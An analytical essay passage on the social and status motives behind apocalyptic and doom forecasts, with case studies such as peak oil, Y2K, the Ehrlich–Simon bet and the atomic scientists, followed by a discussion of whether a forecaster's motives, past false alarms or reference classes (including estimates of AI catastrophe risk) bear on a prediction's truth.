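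A more serious problem is that most of these studies only measured motives and beliefs at the same time. Across all motives, effects in experiments were about half as strong as in other studies. Experiments on social motives showed no significant effect on average, and nobody had run any on group image. A wish for acceptance may therefore result from the belief rather than cause it. The Adventist farmers whom Graybill studied lost their neighbours' respect after they converted, and a man who tells his colleagues that the moon landings were faked may find that some of them avoid him.

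If social motives affect apocalyptic belief only through conspiracy belief, we can estimate the correlation between them by multiplying 0.16, the correlation between social motives and conspiracy belief, by 0.51, the highest correlation between conspiracy and apocalyptic belief in the pandemic study. The result is about 0.08, which is less than 1 per cent of the variance. Social motives may also affect apocalyptic belief more directly, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, and the research on conspiracy theories isn't enough to tell which.

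### Feeling special

*Need for uniqueness*, the desire to feel different from other people, is the measured trait closest to Ruth's private satisfaction on the train. Lantian and colleagues (2017), in *I Know Things They Don't Know!*, found that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs felt this need more strongly and were more likely to think they had information that others lacked. In two experiments, they tried to strengthen the need in some participants and weaken it in others. The first group became somewhat more inclined to believe in a conspiracy. The experiments are better evidence than a survey because they suggest that the need came first.

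The studies as a whole give less reason for confidence. Biddlestone and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.18 between need for uniqueness and conspiracy belief, but also signs that journals had published mainly the studies that found an effect. When they corrected for this, the correlation fell to 0.01, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.17.

They doubted the corrected figure because a later study had found that people who endorse conspiracy theories in public seem more unique to others. But a belief can make people seem unique even if they didn't adopt it for that reason. In a second large review, CREST's *Conspiracy Theories and Extremism*, Bettina Rottweiler and Paul Gill of University College London found a correlation of 0.11, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance.

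Neither review found a reliable association with low self-esteem, which counts against a common version of the explanation, that people who feel worthless use a grand belief to make up for it. Narcissism, an inflated view of oneself that needs other people's admiration, had a stronger association, with a correlation of 0.23 in the CREST review. A flattering belief may therefore appeal more to people who already think highly of themselves, as the preppers' low humility also suggests.

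Reactance was also among the stronger predictors in Biddlestone and colleagues' analysis, and one of the few for which future studies were likely to find only positive correlations. It could explain why some people reject official accounts even if they have no wish to feel special. It would not explain apocalyptic belief in a strict church very well, because members must accept a great deal on authority.

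### Groups that feel slighted

*Collective narcissism* is the belief that one's group is exceptional and is denied what it deserves. Earlier reviews cited by Biddlestone and colleagues put its correlation with conspiracy belief at 0.34, and CREST put it at 0.30. Collective narcissism therefore accounts for 9 to 12 per cent of the variance in conspiracy belief, several times as much as social motives in general.

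In both reviews, just identifying with a group made no reliable difference. Ruth's pride when her congregation sings together is ordinary group identity. Anger that the city laughs at the people who will one day rebuild it would be closer to collective narcissism, which does predict conspiracy belief.

Collective narcissism was strongly associated with belief in a conspiracy theory mainly when the theory accused another group. For example, researchers have studied the belief that Polish and Russian authorities were hiding the truth about the 2010 Smoleńsk air crash, which killed Poland's president. Someone who thinks the world doesn't give Poland the recognition it deserves will find this easier to believe. If the same holds for apocalyptic belief, collective narcissism should predict belief in stories with an enemy, such as a war between the sons of light and the sons of darkness, better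 than belief in stories about a flood or a comet.

In the CREST review, perceived discrimination had the strongest correlation with conspiracy belief, at 0.54. People who report discrimination may be right, and people whom officials have treated unfairly have reason to suspect officials, however they feel about their own dignity. The correlation therefore doesn't necessarily support the theory that humiliated peoples turn to prophets. Relative deprivation, which earlier sociologists favoured as an explanation, had a correlation of only 0.12.

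### Wanting rank, and wanting chaos

Researchers have studied the status motive less than the other two. Biddlestone and colleagues planned to include dominance (rank gained by force or intimidation) and prestige (rank that others grant freely), but left out both because too few studies had measured them. The largest review of motives for conspiracy belief therefore gives no estimate for the motive that critics of apocalyptic movements mention most. The CREST review found a correlation of 0.24 with social dominance orientation, but as with the preppers, liking hierarchy isn't the same as wanting to rise in it.

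Research on the *need for chaos* connects status more directly with images of destruction. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, define it as a wish to tear down the political order. One item on their questionnaire describes a fantasy in which a natural disaster kills most of humanity and a small group starts again. In eight studies of Americans, people who scored higher were more willing to share hostile political rumours, even after the researchers allowed for party loyalty. The researchers argued that the need arises when people who care a great deal about status feel that society has shut them out. In their view, such people have little to lose if the order collapses and may hope to gain status in the next one.

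This resembles Norman Cohn's picture of landless medieval labourers who followed a prophet because no town would have given them any rank. But the questionnaire measures what people want, and apocalyptic belief is about what they expect. Someone may enjoy imagining a flood while thinking it very unlikely, and people can share a rumour without believing it. The studies also can't show that frustrated ambition came first, because people who despise society may not try hard to succeed in it.

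The need for chaos might explain why some people in Billet and colleagues' survey both welcomed the end of the world and supported extreme action. A researcher could test this by giving both questionnaires to the same people. The need for chaos would be a poor explanation for members of an avertive movement, who expect a catastrophe and spend their free time trying to prevent it.

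## Have alarms about technology and resources drawn on the same motives?

Since the nineteenth century, forecasters have used production figures and laboratory results, rather than scripture or visions, to warn that civilisation would run out of coal, food or oil, or that its own inventions would destroy it. Outsiders can check such arguments, so these alarms include some in which the people who gained from the warning were also right.

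In *Outsiders* (1963), the sociologist Howard Becker described one way people gain from a warning. He used the term *moral entrepreneurs* for people who campaign to have something treated as a danger and for those who then enforce the rules against it. The enforcers' jobs depend on the danger, so they have to show both that their work succeeds and that the problem is still there. Becker's main example was the US Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which campaigned for the federal marijuana law of 1937. He thought many campaigners sincerely wanted to help the people they set out to restrain, but that a campaigner who wins loses his occupation and may look for another evil to fight.

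### Panics about media and the young

A *technology panic* is a wave of public alarm, out of proportion to the evidence, about a new technology. Many of the best-known examples concern children. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) compares her warning with later ones about comic books, television, video games and smartphones.

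Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People come to see a new technology as a force they can't control, and blame it for something that already worries them, such as teenage violence. Politicians take up the worry because it lets them look like champions of children, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists gain funding and prestige, but they have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they repeat the questions others asked about radio. Before they have useful results, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that.

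Orben cites Senator Estes Kefauver as a politician who benefited, saying he investigated the Superman series in 1954, made a name for himself and ran for president. But Kefauver was already famous for his televised hearings on organised crime, and he had first sought the presidency in 1952, so the comics investigation can't have done much to launch him. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham fits Becker's description better. His 1954 book blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, won him a national audience and helped bring about restrictions on what comics could contain. Wertham had run a low-cost clinic in Harlem for years, so he probably did care about children.

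People who dislike regulation can use the word "panic" to argue against it. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (Center for Data Innovation, 2023) argues that fears of new technologies rise and fall in a predictable cycle, and that policymakers should therefore postpone new rules. Orben's work doesn't support that inference. She defines a technology panic by how worried people are, and she complains that science is too slow to establish whether they are right. In a later statement from the University of Cambridge, she said that researchers were being asked to hold a billion-dollar industry to account without the tools to produce good evidence quickly.

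Panics about new media differ from forecasts of collapse in who is thought to be at risk. Orben notes that critics of a new medium seldom fear for themselves. They worry about children or some other group with little power, which puts the critics in a flattering position. Someone who expects the oil to run out expects to suffer along with everyone else, so any flattery has to come from having foreseen the shortage or prepared for it.

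Alarms about technology and alarms about resources also end differently. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. A panic about radio can therefore fade as a generation of listeners grows up. Familiarity with petrol doesn't change how much oil is left, so it gives people no similar reason to stop worrying about shortages.

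### Peak oil

Because oil is finite, production must eventually peak and then decline. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted on this basis that American production would peak by about 1970, and conventional production did. In the 2000s, members of a movement in the United States came to believe that world production was about to peak and that industrial society would collapse as a result.

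Schneider-Mayerson (2013), in *National Decline as the End of the World*, estimated that more than 200,000 Americans adopted this belief between 2005 and 2010. He ran two surveys, with about 1,000 and 600 respondents, and observed the movement for three years. Resilience's *Peak Oil* (2017), a sympathiser's review of his later book, explains that the survey sample came from the readers of two blogs, one by James Howard Kunstler, who wrote the bestseller *The Long Emergency*, and the other by Kathy McMahon, a psychologist known as "Peak Shrink". Between 75 and 80 per cent of the respondents were men, and about 90 per cent were white. Most were well educated and middle-aged. Over half called themselves liberal or very liberal, and 7 per cent called themselves conservative.

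Nearly three-quarters of respondents to a survey on a doom-minded blog had stockpiled goods, one in five had changed occupation, and only 11 per cent had done nothing to prepare. Readers who volunteer for such a survey are probably more committed than the average believer, which may be why so many had acted.

These would usually count as serious commitments, but believers often had no group nearby to impress. Bello (2021), in *Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, Peak Oil. Apocalyptic Environmentalism and Libertarian Political Culture*, reports that more than half of the believers had never met another one in person. Twenty-six respondents had left their partners because of their convictions, and half of those had never met a fellow believer either. In the small Unification Church group, by contrast, members made friends first and accepted the doctrine later. Most peak oil believers seem to have come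 to the belief through reading, and many lost standing because of it. Friends and relatives called them "kooks" and "crackpots", and many stopped mentioning the subject. They may still have earned some respect on internet forums, but there were better ways to win the admiration of the people around them.

Self-image is a more plausible motive. McMahon told her readers that distress about the environment was a sign of good mental health and that blind trust in human ingenuity was a sign of pathology. A believer whose family thought he was unstable could conclude that he was the sane one. Do the Math's *Programmed to Ignore?* describes a poll on another forum for people worried about resources, in which 43 of 114 respondents reported the Myers-Briggs personality type INTJ, which is usually said to be rare and is associated with independent thinking. The poll is poor evidence of what the respondents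 were like, because they chose to take part and the Myers-Briggs questionnaire is unreliable, but it may be better evidence of how they liked to see themselves.

Yale-NUS's *Peak Oil* says that many in the movement also hoped the collapse would end industrial civilisation, and Bello describes some as excited by the prospect of a world where people would have to reinvent the rules. Schneider-Mayerson (2013), in *Disaster Movies and the ‘Peak Oil’ Movement*, traces this hope of regeneration partly to Hollywood. Three-quarters of his respondents had seen *Mad Max*, but so had many people who never worried about oil.

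Schneider-Mayerson's explanation is closer to group identity. He argues that these men took American supremacy and endless growth so much for granted that they experienced failed wars and a recession as the end of the world. He also sees in the movement's novels a wish to restore an older kind of masculinity, since the heroes tend to be practical men and the women tend to obey them. The novels are weak evidence for this, because there were only about a dozen and, by Bello's account, opinion on the forums was far from unanimous. The journalist Kurt Cobb suggested a simpler reason for the large number of men, which is that many believers came from the oil industry, where most employees are men. The timing also fits a response to evidence at least as well as it fits wounded national pride, since the price of oil rose steeply for several years before 2008, as the theory predicted.

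The leaders of the peak oil movement had more to gain. EnergyWire's *Has 'peak oil' gone the way of the Flat Earth Society?* (2013) reports that the theorists rose high in academic departments and gained celebrity and political influence. When the University of Maryland sponsored a conference in 2006, Resilience's *Peaksters on the Potomac* (2006) said the event gave the movement "street cred" in Washington. Dramatic forecasts could also make a speaker prominent. Resilience's *Peak freaks* describes how organisers gave two prominent slots to Michael Ruppert, who told audiences they were seeing the beginning of the end of industrial civilisation and also claimed that the US government had orchestrated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

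The best evidence that such rewards affected what people believed comes from an insider, the writer John Michael Greer. In Resilience's *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (2016), he says the movement assumed that geology alone would decide how fast oil came out of the ground. He and others had pointed out by 2007 that prices mattered too, because expensive oil leads consumers to use less and makes drilling in difficult places worthwhile. In his view the movement ignored them because it was so invested in its forecasts, "with their apparent promise of public recognition and funding". Although Greer had a reason to tell the story this way, since it makes him one of the few who saw clearly, his point about prices was correct.

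American crude oil production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to a record 13.7 million in 2025, and much of the increase came from shale. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecast 13.8 million for 2026. World production also reached a record in 2025, growing by 3.5 per cent, according to Dalrymple's *Electrification and security* (2026). Gulf News' *Global oil demand expected to decline by 1.6 mb/d in 2026* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expected world supply to shrink in 2026, the year the Strait of Hormuz closed, and then to pass 110 million barrels a day in 2027. A shortage caused by a blocked shipping route is not the kind the movement predicted.

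When Schneider-Mayerson surveyed believers again after the shale boom began, only 10 per cent had reconsidered their belief. The others had largely shifted to expecting catastrophe from climate change. This resembles the way religious groups have explained away a failed date, except that climate change has strong scientific support of its own. People who had lost interest were less likely to fill in a second questionnaire, so the true share who changed their minds may have been higher.

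### The year 2000 bug

For decades programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A computer that read "00" as 1900 might miscalculate someone's age, reject a valid credit card or stop working. Almost every engineer who examined the problem agreed it was real, but they disagreed about how far the failures would spread. A minority expected power grids and banks to fail together.

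The Canadian computer consultant Peter de Jager did the most to publicise the problem, beginning with a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000". He became a celebrated speaker, and in this he resembled Becker's moral entrepreneurs. But early in 1999, while public interest was still growing, he announced that programmers had done enough to avoid disaster, and he spent New Year's Eve on an aeroplane to show that he meant it. This suggests that attention was not his main motive, since he could have had more of it by keeping the alarm going for another ten months.

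Gary North, an American writer who wanted society to live under biblical law, expected the Y2K bug to bring down the modern state and thought this would give Christians a chance to rebuild. His newsletter was called *Remnant Review*, a title that flattered subscribers by suggesting that they were the few who would be left. Some of his readers moved to the country and bought generators. Many other people made smaller preparations. Schneider-Mayerson, quoted in Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson “Peak Oil Apocalyptic Environmentalism and Libertarian Political Culture”*, cites a figure of 36 per cent of Americans who planned to stockpile food and water. Most of them can't have been survivalists, since governments were advising people to keep a few days' supplies and bottled water costs very little.

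Companies and governments worldwide spent about $300 billion on Y2K repairs, by a common estimate, and very little went wrong. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and more than 150 of them received the wrong assessment of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about why so little went wrong that night. The Australian economist John Quiggin and other sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia started late and spent much less, but had hardly any more problems than the United States or Britain. Most small firms that did nothing also coped. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from corrected software that others had paid for. Programmers had also found and fixed many faults that would otherwise have disrupted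 payrolls, pensions and bank accounts.

Both sides can be largely right. The sceptics' comparison is good evidence that much of the checking was wasteful, especially of machines that barely used the date, but it doesn't show that banks could have left their main systems alone. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it looks the same afterwards as a false alarm, unless somebody left a similar system unrepaired. Many of the people who exaggerated the problem were also selling repairs, so the desire for money explains their behaviour at least as well as the desire for status.

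### Ehrlich, Simon and five metals

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by writing that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Many scientists and politicians shared his general fear, though not necessarily his certainty.

The book made him famous. He appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* about twenty times and helped found the organisation Zero Population Growth, which gained members rapidly after his early appearances. He had formed his views before these large rewards came, and he already had a secure position at a leading university. His wife Anne helped write the book, but the publisher left her name off the cover, so a wish for fame can hardly explain her part in it.

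Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people in the 1970s, but not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than the population grew. Ehrlich later argued that his warnings had helped by prompting action. That may be a fair defence of the book as a whole, which called for birth control and agricultural reform, but not of its prediction about the 1970s, because he had said no crash programme could prevent those deaths.

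The economist Julian Simon thought people would respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

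Simon was right about that decade, but he was also lucky. Economists who tested the same bet across the twentieth century found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods, because metal prices swing widely with recessions and wars. The bet was also a poor test of the forecast about food.

Both men had status at stake. Simon was a little-known professor when he watched Ehrlich on television, and he later told a reporter that he had felt helpless against someone with such an audience: "What could I do? Go talk to five people?" The bet gave him an audience too. Even if Simon wanted Ehrlich to be wrong because he resented his fame, Ehrlich was still wrong about the price of copper. Losing did Ehrlich little harm among his peers. In the same year he received a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology. The prizes recognised his scientific work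 as well as his warnings, but they show that a forecaster can be badly wrong in public and keep the respect of the people he most wants to impress.

### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project sent the government a secret memorandum. The Franck Report, named after their chairman, the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan and warned that an arms race would follow. The scientists wrote that they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

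Ruth, the bookkeeper, has the same thought about the other passengers on her train. For the scientists it was true, because the bomb was a secret. The thought may have flattered them, but nobody could have admired them for a warning they were forbidden to publish.

After Hiroshima they did gain a public role. Physicists who had been obscure a year earlier testified to Congress and helped defeat a bill that would have given the army great influence over atomic energy. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the seven, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and used it to frighten readers into demanding international control. Many of the scientists felt guilty about what they had built. Wanting to think of themselves as good men is a self-image motive, but they would have had no reason to feel guilty if the bomb had been harmless.

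The atomic scientists' influence was also precarious. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Supporting the programme would have been better for his status, which suggests that status was not his only motive.

The Doomsday Clock first appeared on the *Bulletin*'s cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose that time because it looked good on the page. Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet test, and for years he decided the settings himself. A board of experts now decides them, and since 2025 the clock has been set at less than a minute and a half to midnight. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay critical of such forecasts, describes the clock as a way of turning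 scientists' subjective sense of doom into an annual media event. This is a fair description of the method, since the clock doesn't measure a probability and its setting makes headlines every January.

The scientists' more specific forecasts were fairly accurate. The Franck Report said other countries might need three or four years to catch up with the United States, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb a little over four years after the report. The arms race the scientists predicted also happened, and in 1962 the two powers came close to war over missiles in Cuba. Beyond War, the campaign that grew out of Creative Initiative, was still responding to the same danger twenty years later. Some of the scientists also insisted that only a world government could prevent catastrophe, and so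 far they have been wrong.

*Palladium* offers an explanation for all these alarms that doesn't depend on the forecasters' motives. Since the First World War, it argues, Western audiences have wanted stories in which technology destroys civilisation, and they lose interest in each one after twenty or thirty years. In the nineteenth century, intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. If so, the people who warned about coal may have wanted recognition as much as Ehrlich did, but had no audience to give it to them. But the public also had a reason to be interested in nuclear war, because people had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

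### Earth First! and the question of what comes after

Most of these forecasters wanted to prevent a collapse, or at least survive it. The radical environmental group Earth First! split partly over whether anything good for humans would come after a collapse.

Dave Foreman, a former Washington lobbyist for the Wilderness Society, founded Earth First! with four friends in April 1980, after a week of hiking in a Mexican desert. Lee (1995) shows in *Earth First!* that most of them had spent years working for mainstream environmental organisations. They resemble the frustrated minor clergy who led medieval movements, but their frustration had a plain political cause. The US Forest Service had just reviewed 62 million acres of wild land. The lobbyists had asked for only about half of it to be protected, and the Forest Service recommended protecting 15 million acres. Foreman then went home to New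 Mexico, where ranchers he had considered friends turned against him and some sent him death threats.

The members believed that an ecological crisis was close, and they modelled their group on a tribe of hunter-gatherers. At first they could hope that such a tribe would survive in the wilderness after industry collapsed. By the late 1980s they had split into two wings. Foreman's wing cared about wild nature for its own sake and had little hope for human society. In 1987 a contributor to its journal, writing as Miss Ann Thropy, suggested that AIDS might be good for the planet. The other wing thought that saving nature required social justice, and expected people to learn to live differently. Foreman left in 1990. Lee describes Foreman's wing as apocalyptic and the other as millenarian, because only the other wing promised people a better world.

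The belief in collapse alone offered Foreman's followers no place in the future, so belonging to the saved is unlikely to have been its main attraction. They could still take pride in defending the wilderness without compromise, whether or not they survived. The split therefore fits a self-image motive better than a hope of future rank. Doctrine may also have mattered less to the split than it seems. Lee notes that the factions formed partly by generation and region. Mike Roselle, who sided with the social justice wing, was the youngest founder and the only one without strong ties to the Southwest.

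### Does it help to call them religions?

Schneider-Mayerson calls the peak oil movement "quasi-religious". Its members described learning about oil depletion much as converts describe finding God, and he calls Kunstler its Jeremiah. The reviewer for Resilience accepts the comparison. The Energy Skeptic blogger, who had followed the subject since 2000, objects that his book smears people who reached their conclusion from scientific evidence. The blogger also complains that the book spends pages on disaster films and hardly mentions the geologists.

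The objection is partly right, because a resemblance to religion doesn't explain why anyone held the belief. An explanation would need to identify a cause of religious belief that was also present here. The best-documented cause of conversion is friendship with believers, and most peak oil believers had no such friends in person. The scientists in Chicago were friends and colleagues, but they also knew how the bomb worked. The comparison is more useful for understanding what happened after the forecast failed, since most of the respondents still expected a catastrophe, but from a different cause.

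The label "religion" can also be too broad to distinguish anyone. Greer argues that industrial society has two main secular religions, one of progress and one of apocalypse. By that definition Simon was as religious as Ehrlich, and only the prices of tungsten and other metals could settle their bet.

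## Does a motive show that a prediction is false?

Few people who hear a warning of catastrophe can check it as easily as Ehrlich and Simon checked the price of metals, so they may be tempted to judge the person giving the warning instead. If he enjoys being a prophet, or would lose his friends by doubting, they may conclude that he is wrong.

Rejecting a prediction because of the motive behind it is an example of the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who dreamed of a snake eating its own tail and woke with the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring. Experiments later confirmed the ring structure, and chemists accept it even though the idea came from a dream.

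In 1941 the British writer C. S. Lewis gave the name *Bulverism* to a common form of the mistake, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains how he came to be so silly. The name comes from an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers that her husband only says so because he is a man, and Ezekiel concludes that he need never refute anyone. Lewis compared this with trying to find out whether a man has a large bank balance by studying his wishes. The only way to find out is to do the sum. The man's wishes are relevant only if he has added incorrectly, when they may explain the error.

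The example suits Lewis's argument because anyone can do the sum. If the records had burned and a lender had only the man's word, it would matter a great deal whether he would have claimed the same balance with an empty account.

### When the origin of a belief matters

McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, denies that the genetic fallacy exists, because the origin of a belief is sometimes good evidence about it. Suppose a driver believes her tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full". A friend then discovers that the wire to the gauge is cut, so the reading doesn't depend on how much fuel is in the tank. The driver has lost her reason for thinking the tank is full, but she has no reason to think it is empty. If the friend had instead found that the factory installed the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, the driver would have a reason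 to think it is empty.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) sets out the argument that critics need. They must show that something explains why a person holds a belief, and that this cause has no connection with whether the belief is true. The wish for status or belonging usually meets the second condition. A doting mother who would admire her son whatever he did is not justified in thinking him admirable. He may still be admirable, so the argument shows only that her opinion is no guide to whether he is.

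Critics often underestimate how much they have to show, which is that the motive explains the belief so completely that evidence played no part in it. As Kahane points out, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this casts no doubt on relativity. If Ruth, the bookkeeper, had joined her study circle to be admired and then found good independent evidence that the cities would burn, her vanity would explain only why she joined.

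The evidence about apocalyptic belief rarely meets this standard. Most men who failed the examinations, as Hong Xiuquan did, never became prophets, and surveys have found only a weak link between social motives and conspiracy belief. Finding a motive therefore usually justifies giving someone's word less weight, but not ignoring it.

### How much is a loyal believer's word worth?

Invented numbers can illustrate how large the discount might be. Suppose an independent judge agrees with 80 per cent of true warnings and 20 per cent of false ones. Her agreement is four times as likely if a warning is true as if it is false, and this ratio measures how much anyone can learn from her agreement.

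Now suppose that half of all judges belong to a group whose members agree with every warning out of loyalty, and that outsiders can't tell who they are. If a warning is true, the probability that a randomly chosen judge agrees with it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. The ratio of the first probability to the second falls from 4 to 1.5.

The table applies these figures to 1,000 warnings, 100 of which are true, so each warning has a 10 per cent chance of being true before anyone gives an opinion.

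| Who agrees | True warnings agreed with | False warnings agreed with | Chance that a warning is true, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent judge | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% |
| A judge who has an even chance of being loyal | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 14% |
| A judge who is certainly loyal | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |

Even when the judge is certainly loyal, her agreement leaves the chance that the warning is true at 10 per cent. She would have agreed whatever the facts were, so her agreement is no evidence for or against the warning. Her loyalty affects only the claims that others accept on her word. Measurements that anyone can repeat are worth as much from her as from a stranger.

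A judge's disagreement keeps its full weight as evidence, because loyal judges in this example never disagree. The chance of disagreement is 0.1 if the warning is true and 0.4 if it is false, the same one-to-four ratio as for an independent judge. Outsiders should give more weight to one member of a close-knit group rejecting its prediction than to another member supporting it.

Agreement among many members can be surprisingly weak evidence that a warning is true. Suppose there is an even chance that all ten members of a congregation are loyal and would agree with the warning whether or not it was true, and that otherwise all ten judge independently. Unanimous agreement is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false, which makes it weaker evidence than a single member's agreement. Ten independent judges would all agree with a true warning only about one time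 in nine, so unanimity is mainly a sign of loyalty.

McBrayer thinks that the origin of a belief can also count against it, as with the badly fitted float. Someone with a strong need for uniqueness might adopt beliefs because most people reject them. If most people usually have good reasons for rejecting them, beliefs adopted this way will usually be false. But the fact that this person holds a belief then shows only that it is unpopular, so anyone who already knew that learns nothing from it.

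### Does it matter that past alarms failed?

Critics can also leave motives aside and point out that many past predictions of catastrophe were wrong. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked this argument in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after reading a social media thread about coffee. The argument was that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be harmless, so AI will be harmless too.

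Alexander replied that one failed alarm shows only that alarms can fail, which everybody knew. Anyone who looks for failed alarms will find some, just as they could find neglected dangers such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To draw a conclusion from the past, someone would have to show that people panic over nothing more often than they ignore real dangers. He thought that nobody had shown this and that it might be impossible to show. He also admitted that people on his own side argue the same way. They like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard discovered how one could work, but this is hardly evidence that superintelligent AI is possible.

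He is right about single examples, but the coffee thread is easy to refute. Past failures are much better evidence when they come from the same method. McBrayer's example is a charlatan who has wrongly announced the end of the world every year for many years. The charlatan's next announcement deserves very little attention, and so does a new date calculated from the Book of Daniel, after so many others have passed. These failures are weak evidence about a forecaster who relies on chemistry.

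Someone who always predicts that nothing terrible will happen will have an excellent record, but their predictions will be useless. In an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined a queen whose advisers are supposed to watch a volcano. Some of them secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" on it. They are right almost every day, while the honest advisers sometimes raise false alarms. But the words on the rock would be the same on the morning of an eruption, so they give the queen no information about the volcano.

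Lists of failed alarms can also include warnings that people heeded, as may have happened with the year 2000 bug. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless. It found evidence of a real risk in about a third of them, including acid rain. Critics had called acid rain little or no threat to American forests, but a federal programme later found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. In another third of the cases the science was still unsettled, and only four cases were clear mistakes.

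This is good evidence that such lists are unreliable, but not that false alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a mistake only if a government had acted and scientists were later highly confident that there was no danger. The false claim that a common childhood vaccine caused autism frightened many parents, but it didn't qualify because no government restricted the vaccine. The cases also all came from people complaining of needless regulation, so they aren't a fair sample of warnings.

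### Which cases should we compare it with?

A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers. A new kind of catastrophe has no obvious reference class, so the estimate depends heavily on which past cases one picks.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used several reference classes to estimate the chance that an AI more capable than humans would cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. The average risk was about 0.005 per cent when he compared AI with other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovas, and almost 7 per cent when he compared it with the arrival of a newly dominant species, including the effect of early humans on large animals.

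He also compared AI with earlier inventions that had seemed threatening, none of which has wiped out humanity. A standard formula estimates the chance of something that has never happened as 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of times it could have happened. This gives the next threatening invention about a 6 per cent chance of causing extinction if there have been seven so far, and about 0.6 per cent if there have been eighty. Another respectable formula, 1/(n + 2), gives 11 per cent for seven inventions. The absence of any extinction so far gives very little basis for choosing among these figures.

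Some people call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's examples with its own. Freitas-Groff accepts part of the objection but thinks the exercise shows which comparisons a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that none of these comparisons helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroid risk, where astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones because the same physical process causes both.

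Their objection applies equally to optimists. If no past case is similar enough to support an estimate of 10 per cent, none can support an estimate of one in a million either.

Even a reference class that looks ideal can mislead. When a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in 1976, American health officials believed that a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. The government vaccinated 40 million people, and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came.

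### Nobody records an extinction

Anyone who looks back over forecasts of human extinction will find that they have all failed so far, however dangerous the world has been, because nobody would be left to record a success.

Philosophers disagree about whether our survival is evidence that the danger was low. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. On 500 of them, the inhabitants faced a 90 per cent chance of extinction over the past century, and on the other 500 they faced a 1 per cent chance. About 50 of the dangerous planets and 495 of the safe ones still have inhabitants. On one view, someone on a surviving planet should think of himself as a random survivor and be about 91 per cent confident that his planet was one of the safe ones. On the other view, he should stay at 50 per cent, because he could not have observed anything but his own survival.

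The dispute hardly matters for a recent danger. People survived for many thousands of years without nuclear weapons, but that is poor evidence about how long they will survive with them.

Most of the failed predictions in the history of apocalyptic movements can't be excused in this way either. The flood Dorothy Martin predicted and the famines Ehrlich predicted would have left people alive in other parts of the world to report them, so we would know if either prediction had been right.

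### The ozone warning

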